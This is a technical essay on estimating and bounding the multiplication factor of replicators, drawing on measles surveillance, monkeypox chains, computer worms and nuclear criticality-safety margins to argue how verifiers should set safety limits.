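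The formula also assumes that each person's contact rate stays constant and that people choose contacts without regard to type, so an infected person meets others in proportion to how active those others are. If people with many contacts mainly meet one another, the factor is higher still. In the example, it would reach 2.75 if they met nobody else. A verifier who knows how contact rates vary but not who meets whom therefore cannot treat the corrected value as an upper limit.

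### Types missing from the matrix

A matrix can only cover the types that somebody put into it. Consider a replicator with a factor of 0.8, each of whose successors has a 1 per cent chance of changing into a type with a factor of 1.5. If the changed type never changes back, the full matrix is:

| Parent | Original successors | Changed successors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.792 | 0.008 |
| Changed | 0 | 1.5 |

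The spectral radius is 1.5, but someone who had seen only the original type would report 0.8. One introduction leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.792), or about 4.8, units of the original type. Each produces an average of 0.008 changed units, or about 0.04 per introduction, not counting their descendants. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, a single changed unit has a 58 per cent chance of escaping, so about 2 per cent of introductions escape. After about 32 independent introductions, at least one is more likely than not to have escaped.

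A growth bound on the original type still reduces this risk, since shorter chains offer fewer opportunities to change. For an original factor of *R* and a small chance *u* of changing, the expected number of changed units per introduction is roughly *uR*/(1 − *R*). In the example, lowering *R* from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts this number to about a quarter, and raising *R* to 0.95 multiplies it by about four. If escape requires two changes in succession, and the intermediate type has the same factor as the original, the expected number of fully changed units is the square of the number for one change. About one introduction in 1,200 then escapes at a factor of 0.8. Raising the factor to 0.95 multiplies the expected number of fully changed units by 17. How far the original factor is below one therefore matters more when escape requires more changes.

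Another replicator can also supply a missing type of host. Van den Driessche and Watmough describe two strains of a disease, A and B, where A can infect people who already carry B. Suppose A has a factor of 0.8 if nobody carries B and 2 if everybody does. When half the population carries B, A has a factor of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4 and can spread. A verifier who tested A only in a population without B would have found it subcritical.

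Finally, units of the same replicator can help one another multiply. The standard matrix describes a population in which infections are still rare. Diekmann and colleagues argue that if a disease only lowers birth rates and raises death rates, a factor below one in that matrix generally rules out lasting infection at any level. Van den Driessche and Watmough describe exceptions, including a tuberculosis model in which people with latent infections become infectious sooner if they are exposed again. Hardly anyone is exposed twice while the disease is rare, so this effect does not change the basic reproductive number. But if the effect is strong enough, an outbreak that starts with enough cases can grow and persist even when that number is slightly below one. For replicators that help one another in this way, a growth bound calculated for rare units is reliable only up to a certain population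 size, so a quantity cap has to keep the population below that size.

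## How the factor is estimated

A growth bound is only useful if someone can estimate the multiplication factor. They can calculate it from the mechanism by which units produce successors, or observe the replicator and count the successors. The two methods require different knowledge and fail in different ways.

### Calculation from the mechanism

In the simplest case, the factor is a product of three numbers:

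*R* = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days infectious

If an infected person meets ten others a day, infects 2 per cent of them and stays infectious for four days, *R* is 0.8. The factor of 0.83 for the Code Red worm is the limit of 10,000 addresses multiplied by the chance, about one in 12,000, that an address belonged to a vulnerable machine.

Neutrons can take too many paths for such a simple product, so engineers use a transport calculation. A typical program simulates many neutrons moving through a model of the vessel. At each step it draws at random whether the neutron bounces off a nucleus, is absorbed by one, splits one or leaves the vessel. The number of new neutrons per original neutron gives *k*. The engineer has to know the vessel's dimensions, what everything in and around it is made of, and how likely neutrons of each energy are to react with each kind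 of nucleus. Physicists have measured these probabilities, and engineers can check the whole calculation against experiments.

An operator can calculate *k* for conditions that nobody has observed or would want to, such as a flooded storage rack. But the calculation includes only the routes that somebody thought of. If a worm also spreads through shared folders, a product based on random internet addresses omits those successors and is too low. Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the three inputs might be 20 per cent higher than estimated, a calculated factor of 0.6 might really be 1.04.

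For infections, the hardest input to measure is usually who meets whom. In *Estimation of measles reproduction ratios and prospects for elimination of measles*, Wallinga, Lévy-Bruhl and colleagues (2001) studied eight vaccination programmes in Western Europe. Many patterns of contact between age groups fitted the data about equally well, so the researchers could only narrow *R*₀ to between about 7 and 45. The vaccine coverage needed to stop measles was therefore between 86.6 and 98.1 per cent. They could still classify all eight programmes because none had coverage between these two figures. Four were below the lower figure, which would allow measles to persist, and four had reached the upper one.

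### Estimates from chains that have ended

Small outbreaks allow an estimate without any knowledge of contacts. A chain with a factor of *R* has an average size of 1/(1 − *R*). If the average size of the observed chains is *M*, solving for *R* gives

*R* = 1 − 1/*M*

The monkeypox data that Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith analysed contain 209 cases in 147 chains. The average chain has 1.42 cases, so *R* is 0.30. Counting successors gives the same result. Every case except the first in each chain is another case's successor, so the 209 cases have 62 successors, or 0.30 each. This count doesn't depend on who infected whom, and Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith show that full contact tracing would give the same best estimate of *R* as chain sizes alone.

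If every chain starts with an imported case, the number of chains equals the number of imported cases, so that

*R* = 1 − (imported cases / all cases)

For this version, a health department only has to find out which patients caught the disease abroad.

De Serres, Gay and Farrington (2000), in *Epidemiology of transmissible diseases after elimination*, recommend using both the share of cases that are imported and the sizes of outbreaks to check whether a country has eliminated a disease. They define elimination as a situation in which cases may still occur, but sustained transmission cannot, and outbreaks from imported cases end without intervention. This more or less requires *R* to stay below one.

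*Assessment of the Status of Measles Elimination from Reported Outbreaks* (Gay, De Serres and colleagues, 2004) applied these methods to the United States in 1997–1999. The country reported 338 measles cases in 165 chains, and investigators classified 107 of the cases as imported. The import formula gives 1 − 107/338, or 0.68, but the chain formula gives 1 − 165/338, or 0.51. The estimates differ because at least 58 chains had no known imported source. The true value is closer to 0.51 if unnoticed travellers started those chains, and closer to 0.68 if the chains continued other American outbreaks through missed cases. The import formula counts every case of unknown origin as domestic transmission, so it may overestimate the factor, which is safer than underestimating it.

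Gay and colleagues left out the 122 single-case chains when they estimated *R* from chain sizes. The other 43 chains contained 216 cases, or about five each. If the number of new cases caused by each case follows a Poisson distribution, chains of two or more cases have this average size when *R* is about 0.66. They also estimated *R* from how long the chains lasted, and all three methods gave values between 0.6 and 0.7.

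Both formulas give a result below one, whatever the true factor is. At a factor of 1.5, the chains that die out average 2.7 units. Someone who studied only finished chains would therefore estimate *R* at 0.63, and collecting more finished chains would not correct the error. The verifier has to know about every introduction, including those whose chains are still growing.

### Measles in Canada and the United States

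The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) decides whether countries in the Americas keep their measles elimination status. PAHO (2025) announced on 10 November 2025 that measles had become endemic again in Canada, where the virus had circulated for at least 12 months. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their status on 17 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026). The United States had held the status since 2000 and had confirmed 5,412 cases in 2026 by 12 November. Canada had declared its outbreak over in October but must go 12 months without transmission before it can regain the status.

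*Call it what it is* (2026), an opinion article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the imported share of American cases as roughly 40 per cent in 2001–2011, 10 per cent in 2025 and 6 per cent in early 2026. The import formula turns these shares into estimates of *R* of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.94. The formula no longer applied to the last estimate, because some of the chains were still growing, even though 0.94 would satisfy the growth limit of 0.95 used for flooded fuel racks.

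PAHO bases its decision on whether the same lineage of the virus has circulated for 12 months or more, not on *R*. A chain of infections can last that long even if the factor is below one. A year is about 33 generations of measles, at 11 days each. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.94, one introduction has a 1.6 per cent chance of starting a chain that lasts a year, and a hundred introductions have an 80 per cent chance of starting at least one. Such chains are rarer when some cases infect many more people than others. Losing the status is therefore strong evidence that the factor is too high to be safe, but it doesn't prove that the national factor exceeds one.

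A national factor may not mean much. By 17 April 2025, *Measles Update* (2025) had counted 800 American cases, of which 48 were imported, giving an *R* of 0.94. But 654 of the cases belonged to a single outbreak, mostly in close-knit communities with low vaccination coverage in Texas, New Mexico and Oklahoma. If one imported case started that outbreak and the other 47 were elsewhere, the factor in the rest of the country was about 0.68. For the outbreak, the formula would give 0.998, which is worthless because the outbreak had not ended. The national figure therefore described neither the outbreak nor the rest of the country.

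Canada's cases were even more concentrated. CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status* reported in October 2025 that the country had recorded more than 5,000 cases that year, all but 157 of them from one outbreak. The virus had persisted mainly in under-vaccinated communities, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada (Ljunggren and Steenhuysen, 2025, *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades*).

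Even county figures can be too coarse. *County, district and community-level measles transmission in the United States in 2013−2025* used models at several scales and found that transmission within schools crossed the epidemic threshold after 2022–2023, which surveillance of counties or school districts could not detect. A growth bound for measles would therefore have to apply to each community in which the virus can sustain itself. PAHO's vaccination target already calls for at least 95 per cent coverage with two doses in every community, whereas the American figure of 92.4 per cent is an average over all kindergarten children.

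*R* can also be low on average because most introductions cause little or no further transmission. *A sticky situation* describes an analysis of malaria in 30 countries that had eliminated the disease or were trying to. The yearly estimates of *R* averaged about 0.04, but about 85 per cent were below 0.01, and a few large outbreaks dominated the average.

### Unequal spreading and the amount of evidence needed

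Dispersion describes how unequally successors are spread over units. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, modelled it with the negative binomial distribution, which has a mean *R* and a dispersion parameter. Epidemiologists usually write this parameter *k*, like the neutron factor, but κ avoids confusion. The variance of the number of successors is

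*R* + *R*²/κ

A small κ therefore means that a few units produce most of the successors. As κ grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson distribution.

Proving extinction requires only the mean, but estimating that mean from observations also requires some knowledge of κ. For example, κ affects how many introductions of a replicator must leave no successor before we can exclude a factor of one with 95 per cent confidence.

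If *R* is one and successors follow a Poisson distribution, a unit has no successors with probability e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The chance that three independent introductions all stay quiet is 0.37³, or just under 5 per cent, so three are enough. In the negative binomial case, the chance of no successors is

(1 + *R*/κ)^(−κ)

With *R* = 1 and κ = 0.1 this is 11^(−0.1), or about 79 per cent. Twelve quiet introductions would still happen about 6 per cent of the time, so the test needs 13. The table also includes the values of κ estimated for monkeypox and measles.

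| Distribution of successors | Chance of no successors if *R* = 1 | Quiet introductions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 37% | 3 |
| κ = 0.36 (monkeypox) | 62% | 7 |
| κ = 0.27 (measles) | 66% | 8 |
| κ = 0.1 | 79% | 13 |

At κ = 0.01 the test would need 65 quiet introductions. If κ could be arbitrarily small, no number would be enough, because a replicator that almost always fails but occasionally produces thousands of successors can look harmless for a very long time. The verifier therefore needs a reason to believe κ is not too small, such as a physical limit on how many successors one unit can produce.

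The same problem arises when some introductions do have successors. Blumberg, Worden and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak*, studied an outbreak that began at the Disney theme parks in California in December 2014. They started from the 40 Californians believed to have caught measles there. They did not estimate transmission inside the parks, because nobody would have studied the outbreak if it had stayed small, and this would have biased the result upwards. The 40 cases led to 91 others in California, so there were 91 successors for 131 cases, and *R* was 0.69. This estimate does not depend on κ, but its confidence interval does:

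| Assumed κ | 95% confidence interval for *R* |
|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.50 to 0.98 |
| 0.27 | 0.48 to 1.04 |
| 0.18 | 0.45 to 1.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 to 1.71 |

Only the data in the first row exclude a factor of one. Earlier American outbreaks had given a κ of 0.27, but with a confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.41, so a cautious verifier would not have certified California as subcritical on this evidence.

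Estimates of κ can be badly wrong. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* compared estimates with and without the cases that infected nobody else, which are at the ends of the transmission trees. Leaving these cases out made κ about ten times as large. A verifier who used the larger value would think spreading was far more equal than it was, and would ask for too few introductions.

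### Counts over time

When investigators cannot sort cases into chains, or the chains are still growing, they can compare new cases with earlier ones. If *Iₜ* is the number of new cases on day *t*, and *gₛ* is the share of generation intervals that last *s* days, an estimate of the factor on that day is

*Rₜ* = *Iₜ* / Σ *gₛIₜ₋ₛ*

The sum counts earlier cases, weighted by how likely they are to be infecting somebody now. Imported cases belong in the sum, since they can infect others, but not in *Iₜ*, since nobody in the country infected them. If an investigator includes them in *Iₜ* and imports are steady, the estimate will be about one, even if the true factor is 0.3.

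Unlike the formulas for finished chains, this one can give a value above one, but it is sensitive to reporting delays. Suppose there are 100 new cases every day and none are imported, so the true factor is one. If a fifth of the latest cases have not yet reached the health department, the estimate is 0.8. The investigator can wait for the missing reports, which delays detection of a rise in the factor, or correct for the usual delay, which makes the estimate less certain.

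Misjudging the generation interval causes a subtler error. Gostic and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* that assuming too long an interval pushes the estimate away from one, which makes a declining population's factor look lower than it is. If cases fall by 2 per cent a day and every generation takes five days, the factor is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. Someone who assumed ten-day generations would calculate 0.82 and wrongly conclude that the replicator satisfied a growth bound of 0.9.

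Different methods can also give different estimates from the same counts. *Estimating and modelling the transmissibility of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome CoronaVirus* applied three methods to the 2015 South Korean outbreak and got *R*₀ estimates of 6.4, 5.9 and 2.5. All three are far above one, so the choice of method did not affect the conclusion that the virus could spread. For a system that is supposed to stay below 0.9, the choice could determine whether the system is judged to meet its limit.

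Breban, Vardavas and Blower (2007), in *Theory versus Data*, built a model of individuals that reproduces the case counts of an ordinary epidemic model. They found that the average number of secondary infections in their model does not necessarily mark the threshold between growth and extinction. Case counts alone may therefore not be enough to establish which average has to be below one.

### Missing cases and mild conditions

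Undetected cases can bias an estimate of *R* in either direction. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated surveillance in which health workers notice each case with some probability and may then investigate the rest of its chain. If they don't investigate, long chains look shorter than they are, and the estimate is too low. If they investigate thoroughly but routine reporting is poor, they find nearly all of the large chains but miss many small ones, and the estimate is too high. The estimates were fairly reliable when health workers detected at least 80 per cent of cases.

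The import formula is unaffected if health workers miss the same share of imported and domestic cases, but it gives the wrong *R* if the shares differ. Suppose there are 10 imported cases and 90 domestic ones, so that *R* is 0.9. If doctors test every sick traveller but find only half of the domestic cases, the formula gives 1 − 10/55, or 0.82, which is too low. For malaria, by contrast, the estimate of 0.04 is probably too high. *A sticky situation* notes that reported imports are often less than half of actual ones, while domestic cases in countries without immunity usually cause fever and trigger an investigation.

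Investigators can also join separate chains by mistake. The 209 monkeypox cases formed 125 clusters, and 19 of these contained more than one person infected by an animal. Treating each cluster as a single chain would have raised the estimate of *R* from 0.30 to 0.40. This error is on the safe side because it overestimates *R*. Splitting one chain into several would lower the estimate.

Perhaps the most dangerous error is to observe the replicator under milder conditions than the growth bound is meant to cover. In the California outbreak, about 48 cases appeared in the first generation after the 40 park visitors, a factor of 1.2. For the remaining transmission, the factor was 0.47. By then the public knew about the outbreak, and doctors were probably diagnosing cases faster. The difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09), but if it was real, the overall estimate of 0.69 mixed two different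 situations. To judge whether measles can spread before anyone notices it, a regulator needs the earlier figure of 1.2, whose confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 2.45.

*Evaluating Transmission Heterogeneity and Super-Spreading Event of COVID-19* found an *R* of 0.67 from 135 cases in the Chinese city of Tianjin up to 26 February 2020. The city was under strict controls at the time, so the estimate is a poor guide to how the virus would have spread without them. A software test on a small, well-monitored network has the same limitation. To certify safety under worse conditions than those observed, a verifier has to reproduce the worse conditions in a test or calculate their effect from the mechanism.

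Conditions can also worsen within the observation period. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* reports that the imported share of cases fell from 24 per cent in 2014 to 21 per cent in 2015 and 10 per cent in 2016. The import formula gives 0.76, 0.79 and 0.90 for these years, but the study's estimate for the whole period was 0.79. Estimates from shorter periods show such changes sooner but use fewer cases, so their confidence intervals are wider.

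### Why a specification should use the upper limit

A growth bound of 0.9 could apply to the best estimate of the factor or to its upper confidence limit. The choice matters most when there is little evidence. After one introduction with no successors, the best estimate is zero, which would satisfy any growth bound, but the upper 95 per cent limit is 3.0 if the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution. Four such introductions bring this limit below 0.9, and thirty bring it down to 0.1. If the bound applies to the upper limit, a developer who has done hardly any testing fails and can pass only by collecting more evidence.

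Requiring the upper 95 per cent limit, rather than the best estimate, to be below 0.9 also controls how often a dangerous system passes. If the true factor is just above 0.9 and the estimates scatter evenly around it, the best estimate will be below 0.9 about half the time. The upper limit will be below 0.9 at most about one time in twenty, if the model behind it is correct.

Underestimating the factor also does more damage than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose the best estimate is 0.9, but the true factor is equally likely to be 0.82 or 0.98. The expected total harm from one starting unit is 10 units at 0.9, 5.6 at 0.82 and 50 at 0.98. The average of the last two is about 28, so a regulator who planned for 10 units would underestimate the expected harm by almost two thirds.

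The expected frequency of large outbreaks is even more sensitive to the estimates. Blumberg and colleagues calculated how often the United States should expect a measles outbreak of at least 147 cases, the number of US cases in the theme park outbreak, if 60 infected people arrived each year. Using the best estimates from 2001–2011, an *R* of 0.52 and a κ of 0.27, they expected one every 14,200 years. Using the upper limit for *R*, 0.60, and the lower limit for κ, 0.18, they expected one every 140 years.

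A confidence limit covers only the errors that its model includes. In *Assessment of the status of measles elimination in the United States, 2001-2014*, Gastañaduy, Paul and colleagues (2017) estimated *R* at 0.72 from the share of imported cases (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.76) and at 0.45 from the number of generations in each chain (0.40 to 0.49). At least one of these intervals must miss the true value, and collecting more cases of the same kind would narrow both without correcting the error. A cautious regulator would take the highest upper limit, 0.76, and add a margin for errors that the methods share. The result would still apply only to 2001-2014. Gastañaduy and colleagues saw signs that transmission was increasing, and by 2025 the share of imported cases alone gave an estimate of 0.90.

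## How large the margin should be: the practice of nuclear criticality safety

Criticality safety is the branch of nuclear engineering that prevents accidental chain reactions in places such as tanks, storage racks and transport casks. Its practitioners do not accept a calculated *k* of 0.99 just because it is below one. They first estimate how wrong their calculations tend to be by calculating *k* for experiments where they know the true value. Then they lower the limit by a further margin to allow for errors they have not found.

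### From a calculated k to an upper subcritical limit

In a critical experiment, researchers assemble uranium or plutonium and adjust the amount, spacing or water level until the number of neutrons holds steady. At that point *k* is one, regardless of what a computer program calculates. Laboratories have carried out thousands of these experiments, and an international handbook describes many of them in enough detail for others to model them.

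The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current guidance on using critical experiments is *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (2025), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared. The analyst first lists everything about the tank or rack that affects neutrons, under both normal and credible abnormal conditions, and chooses critical experiments that resemble it. The analyst then calculates *k* for each experiment with the same program and nuclear data used for the plant.

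The bias is the average calculated *k* minus the true value. If the calculated values average 0.998 for experiments whose true *k* is 1, the bias is −0.002, so the program makes systems look slightly safer than they are. A positive bias makes systems look less safe than they are, and the analyst normally treats it as zero because the regulator has generally refused to give credit for it.

The program's error varies between systems, so the analyst also deducts a bias uncertainty. In the simplest method, this is the standard deviation of the results (including the experiments' own measurement errors) times a multiplier. The multiplier is large enough to give 95 per cent confidence that the program's results for at least 95 per cent of similar critical systems would be above the value left after the deduction. It is 2.91 for ten experiments, 2.07 for fifty and 1.93 for a hundred.

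The last deduction is the administrative margin, for errors that nobody has identified. What remains is the upper subcritical limit, the highest calculated *k* that the analyst may accept as subcritical. With a bias of −0.002, fifty experiments, a standard deviation of 0.0039 and an administrative margin of 0.05, it is

1 − 0.002 − 0.008 − 0.05 = 0.94

With only ten experiments and the same scatter, the bias uncertainty would be 0.011 and the limit about 0.937.

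The calculation for the plant itself has some random error because the program simulates a finite number of neutrons. An earlier manual, NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001), requires the calculated *k* plus two standard deviations to be below the limit. If the standard deviation is 0.001, a result of 0.937 passes and one of 0.939 fails.

The tank is one more system from the same population as the experiments, so its own bias can be anywhere within their scatter. NRC therefore rejects using the uncertainty of the average bias, which for a hundred experiments is only a tenth of the standard deviation. Similarly, for infections, a precise average *R* for a hundred towns is not a precise estimate for the next town.

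### Why the administrative margin is so large

The usual administrative margin is many times larger than the errors that analysts find. Dranga and Masala (2011), in *Validation of KENO V.a Using ENDF/B-VI and ENDF/B-VII*, modelled 208 critical experiments with uranium and plutonium. With the newer of two sets of nuclear data, the biases were below 0.002 for most types of system. The administrative margin in their Canadian setting was 0.05, at least 25 times larger than those biases.

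The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft staff guidance of 2006 gives reasons for never setting the margin below 0.02. Physicists generally know the relevant nuclear data only to within 1 or 2 per cent, and programmers have occasionally found mistakes in widely used programs that changed the calculated *k* by about as much. For plants that handle low-enriched uranium, the staff had generally accepted a margin of 0.05 without a detailed technical justification, provided the operator had tested the calculation properly. Plants with highly enriched uranium have had larger margins, because *k* is typically more sensitive to changes there.

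The staff also rejected a purely statistical argument for a particular margin. Some operators had argued that their margin covered the difference between two statistical methods, but this shows only that the margin covers errors that one of the methods already includes. If every experiment in the set shares the same error, no statistical analysis of the set will reveal it.

The 0.05 margin is a convention based on experience rather than a formula. Some engineers have moved away from a single figure. The Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Methodology for Determination of the Upper Safety Limit for Criticality Calculations* (2001) leaves the additional margin open, so the analyst must justify a value for each process.

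Regulators have not always agreed on what the margin should cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2001 manual tied it partly to how well an operator can control the process. In its example, a container's size may vary by half an inch, which changes *k* by 0.01 and justifies a margin of 0.02. Five years later, the commission's staff wrote that the margin is only for unknown errors in calculating *k*, and that operators have to allow for variations in the process separately. The later view seems better, because a single margin used for both purposes may be too small if calculation errors and process variations occur together.

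### Whether the experiments are similar enough

A bias applies only to systems that resemble the experiments used to estimate it. The materials in a system and the speed of its neutrons determine which nuclear data the program uses, and different data contain different errors. The area of applicability of a set of experiments is the range of materials, shapes and neutron energies for which the bias estimated from them is valid.

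In an NRC example with highly enriched uranium, the program underestimated *k* by 0.0038 on average for solutions in ordinary water and overestimated it by 0.0012 for solid metal. An analyst who pooled the two groups would find an underestimate of 0.0013, about a third of the correction needed for solutions.

An analyst can also leave the area of applicability without noticing. The neutron energy in one solution made with heavy water lay between the energies in the other two groups, so the experiments appeared to cover it. A trend line through both groups predicted a bias of −0.002, but the true bias was −0.0125. That difference would use up about a fifth of an administrative margin of 0.05.

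Analysts can also calculate how similar two systems are. The index *c*ₖ is the correlation between the errors that uncertain nuclear data would cause in the calculations for the two systems, and it approaches one if the same data errors would affect both in the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff treated 0.95 or more as very high similarity, but warned reviewers not to rely on the index alone. The index depends on estimates of how uncertain the data are, and those estimates keep changing. For spent reactor fuel, a few experiments with mixed uranium and plutonium fuel passed a threshold of 0.8 under older estimates. Under a later set, only a French series designed to imitate spent fuel passed. Under a still newer set, some of the others passed again.

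If no similar experiments exist for some material in the plant, adding two or three that contain it to a set of a hundred hardly helps, because they barely change the average. NRC describes better options. If the material absorbs neutrons, the analyst can leave it out of the model, which raises the calculated *k*, and see whether the plant still passes. The analyst can also exaggerate the uncertainty. For boron-10, a strong absorber whose data are uncertain by no more than about 2 per cent, the analyst can change the amount of boron by 10 per cent and deduct the resulting change in *k*.

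Spent fuel contains many neutron-absorbing substances that appear in few critical experiments. *Bias estimates used in lieu of validation of fission products* describes 2012 guidance that lets applicants deduct 1.5 or 3 per cent of the effect of selected substances, depending on the program and data. If these substances lower *k* by 0.1, the deduction is 0.0015 or 0.003.

### Four ways to turn experiments into a deduction

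The multipliers above belong to the parametric method, which assumes that the results follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the analyst can use a nonparametric method, which uses only the order of the results. With 59 experiments, the lowest result can serve as the limit before the administrative margin is subtracted. The chance that all 59 results fall in the upper 95 per cent of those for similar systems is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the lowest is in the bottom 5 per cent.

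Thirty experiments give only 78.5 per cent confidence, so the analyst has to deduct an extra 0.02. According to the NRC, the works that introduced these deductions do not document where the numbers came from. Engineers believe the deductions are cautious because they are large compared with typical biases.

Whisper, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, automates the choice of experiments. It picks the most similar ones from a library of more than 1,000, weights them by similarity, and uses extreme-value statistics to calculate a deduction. It then adds an allowance for uncertain nuclear data and another 0.005 for undiscovered errors in the program that calculates *k*. The analyst must still choose the part of the margin that depends on the plant.

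TSURFER instead adjusts the nuclear data, within their uncertainties, until the calculations agree as well as possible with many experiments at once. The resulting change in the plant's *k* is an estimate of the bias. This method can use experiments that only partly resemble the plant, but NRC does not yet accept such adjustments as the main method. The estimates of data uncertainty are still immature, and it is unclear how to turn the uncertainty that remains after the adjustment into a limit.

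Perfetti and Rearden (2019) compared TSURFER, Whisper and a program that fits trend lines, for systems with only a few relevant experiments. They tested the predictions against critical experiments with known biases, and checked how much the predictions changed when they varied the available experiments and the estimates of data uncertainty. The second test is important when there is little evidence, because a prediction that depends heavily on which few experiments were available should have a larger margin.

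A long list of experiments can also provide less evidence than its length suggests, because laboratories often run a series with the same fuel and equipment, so one wrong measurement of the fuel affects every result. NRC acknowledges that the standard statistical methods do not account for these shared errors and therefore understate the uncertainty. Dranga and Masala had no clear information about which experiments shared errors, so they calculated the uncertainty as if each group contained only one independent experiment.

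### A margin in k and a margin in kilograms

A system can be far below the threshold in *k* and still be close to an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff therefore distinguish the margin of subcriticality, which is the distance to the threshold in *k*, from the margin of safety, which is the distance in a physical quantity such as mass or spacing. Dry uranium powder has a large margin of subcriticality but a small margin of safety, because water can make it critical. Natural uranium in ordinary water can have a *k* close to one, but no amount of it can become critical.

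A textbook approximation shows how much the two margins can differ. For a sphere of radius *r*,

*k* = *k*∞/(1 + *c*/*r*²)

where *k*∞ is the factor for an unlimited amount of the material, and the term *c*/*r*² accounts for neutrons that leak out. If *k*∞ is 2, a sphere with a *k* of 0.95 has 86 per cent of the critical mass, so adding a sixth more material makes it critical. If *k*∞ is 1.1, a sphere with the same *k* has only half the critical mass. If *k*∞ is below one, there is no critical mass.

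The margin in *R* can be just as misleading. Suppose that a measles patient would infect 15 people if everybody were susceptible. *R* is then 0.95 when 6.3 per cent of the population is susceptible and one when 6.7 per cent is, so a margin of 0.05 disappears if one person in 300 loses immunity. For a disease with a basic reproductive number of 2, the same margin disappears only if one person in 40 does. A growth bound should therefore come with a statement of how far each condition can change before the factor reaches one.

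### Double contingency and the record of accidents

Designers of nuclear plants also follow the double contingency principle, under which an accidental chain reaction must be impossible unless at least two unlikely, independent changes happen at the same time. If a tank can flood and a worker can fill it twice, the tank must stay subcritical after either mishap alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff do not require proof that it would stay subcritical after both. They also allow a smaller margin in *k* for abnormal conditions than for normal ones, provided the abnormal conditions are unlikely and operators would quickly notice and correct them.

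Accidents have mostly come from conditions that the calculations did not cover. The Los Alamos review of criticality accidents, LA-13638, describes 22 accidents in plants that process nuclear material and attributes none of them to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst. In 21 cases, the material was in a solution or slurry, which can easily end up in a vessel of the wrong shape.

The most recent of the 22 accidents happened at Tokaimura in Japan on 30 September 1999. Workers preparing enriched uranium for an experimental reactor poured uranium solution from buckets into a wide precipitation tank to save time. The limit was 2.4 kg of uranium per batch, but the tank contained about 16.6 kg when the chain reaction started. A jacket of cooling water around the tank reflected neutrons back into it. The reaction continued for about 20 hours, until other workers drained the jacket. Two of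 the three workers closest to the tank died.

A larger margin in *k* would have made little difference at Tokaimura, because the tank held almost seven times the permitted mass. A single decision to change the procedure defeated both the limit on mass and the narrow vessels that the workers were supposed to use, which had looked like independent protections. If two protections each fail in one year out of a hundred, both would fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years if the failures were independent, but it could be as often as once in a hundred years if one cause disables both.

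### What carries over to pathogens and software

Critical experiments are useful because a steady number of neutrons shows, without any calculation, that the true factor is one. An infection whose case numbers stay level for years also has a factor of about one, but nobody has measured who meets whom in such a population as precisely as engineers measure a tank, and nobody can rebuild the population to repeat the experiment. Epidemiologists can compare one estimate with another, but they can rarely check an estimate against a known factor.

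Software is more promising because researchers could run a harmless self-copying program on a closed test network, adjust how many machines each copy can reach until the number of copies holds steady, and check whether their calculation gives a factor of one. Repeating this on fifty networks would let them estimate the bias and scatter of their calculations. They would also need to show that the real network falls within the area of applicability, which is difficult if the test networks are small and their users are not real.

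The factor must also stay the same between the test and the use of its result. Neutrons do not change their behavior when engineers detect them, but in the California measles outbreak the factor seems to have fallen once the public knew about the outbreak. A bias estimated from data before that point could be wrong afterward. Analysts already have to reconsider a validation whenever somebody updates the program that calculates *k*, and with self-copying software, an update can change the replicator as well as the calculation.

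Errors in estimating the multiplication factor are also much larger outside nuclear engineering. The two estimates for measles in the United States in 2001–2014, 0.72 and 0.45, differ by more than five times the customary nuclear margin of 0.05. That margin would therefore be far too small for measles, though it is generous for neutrons.

Finally, reactor operators have some time to respond if *k* rises slightly above one. Atoms release most neutrons at the moment they split, but for uranium-235 about 0.65 per cent are delayed neutrons, which the fragments emit seconds or a minute later. If *k* exceeds one by less than this share, the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so waiting for them slows its growth. At a *k* of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles in about 40 seconds. If no neutrons were delayed, it would double in 0.07 seconds, assuming a generation time of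 a ten-thousandth of a second.

Pathogens have no equivalent of this narrow slow zone, but their long generations can have a similar effect. At a factor of 1.01, measles cases would take more than two years to double. A computer worm with one-minute generations would double in 70 minutes at the same factor, and in under two minutes at a factor of 1.5. When generations are this short, people may not have time to correct a mistaken estimate, so the margin has to be large enough from the start.

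### Deriving a margin instead of copying one

A regulator can begin by deciding how much total harm is tolerable. If each starting unit may lead to an average of at most *H* units in total, including itself, the earlier formula for the total limits the true factor to 1 − 1/*H*. Nuclear engineers can ignore this condition because even at a *k* of 0.99, each stray neutron leads to about a hundred in total, which is still harmless. Their margin only has to ensure that the true *k* is below one. The condition matters when the units are patients, because a hundred cases are much worse than two.

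The second ingredient is the error in the estimate. For infections and worms, *R* is usually a product of several uncertain numbers, so a percentage is more natural than a fixed deduction. If the verifier is confident that the true factor exceeds the estimate by no more than a share *e*, the highest acceptable estimate is

(1 − 1/*H*)/(1 + *e*)

The last column of the table assumes that three inputs, which are multiplied together, are each 20 per cent higher than the verifier thought.

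| Tolerated total per starting unit | Highest true factor | Highest estimate, 5% error | Highest estimate, 25% error | Highest estimate, 73% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

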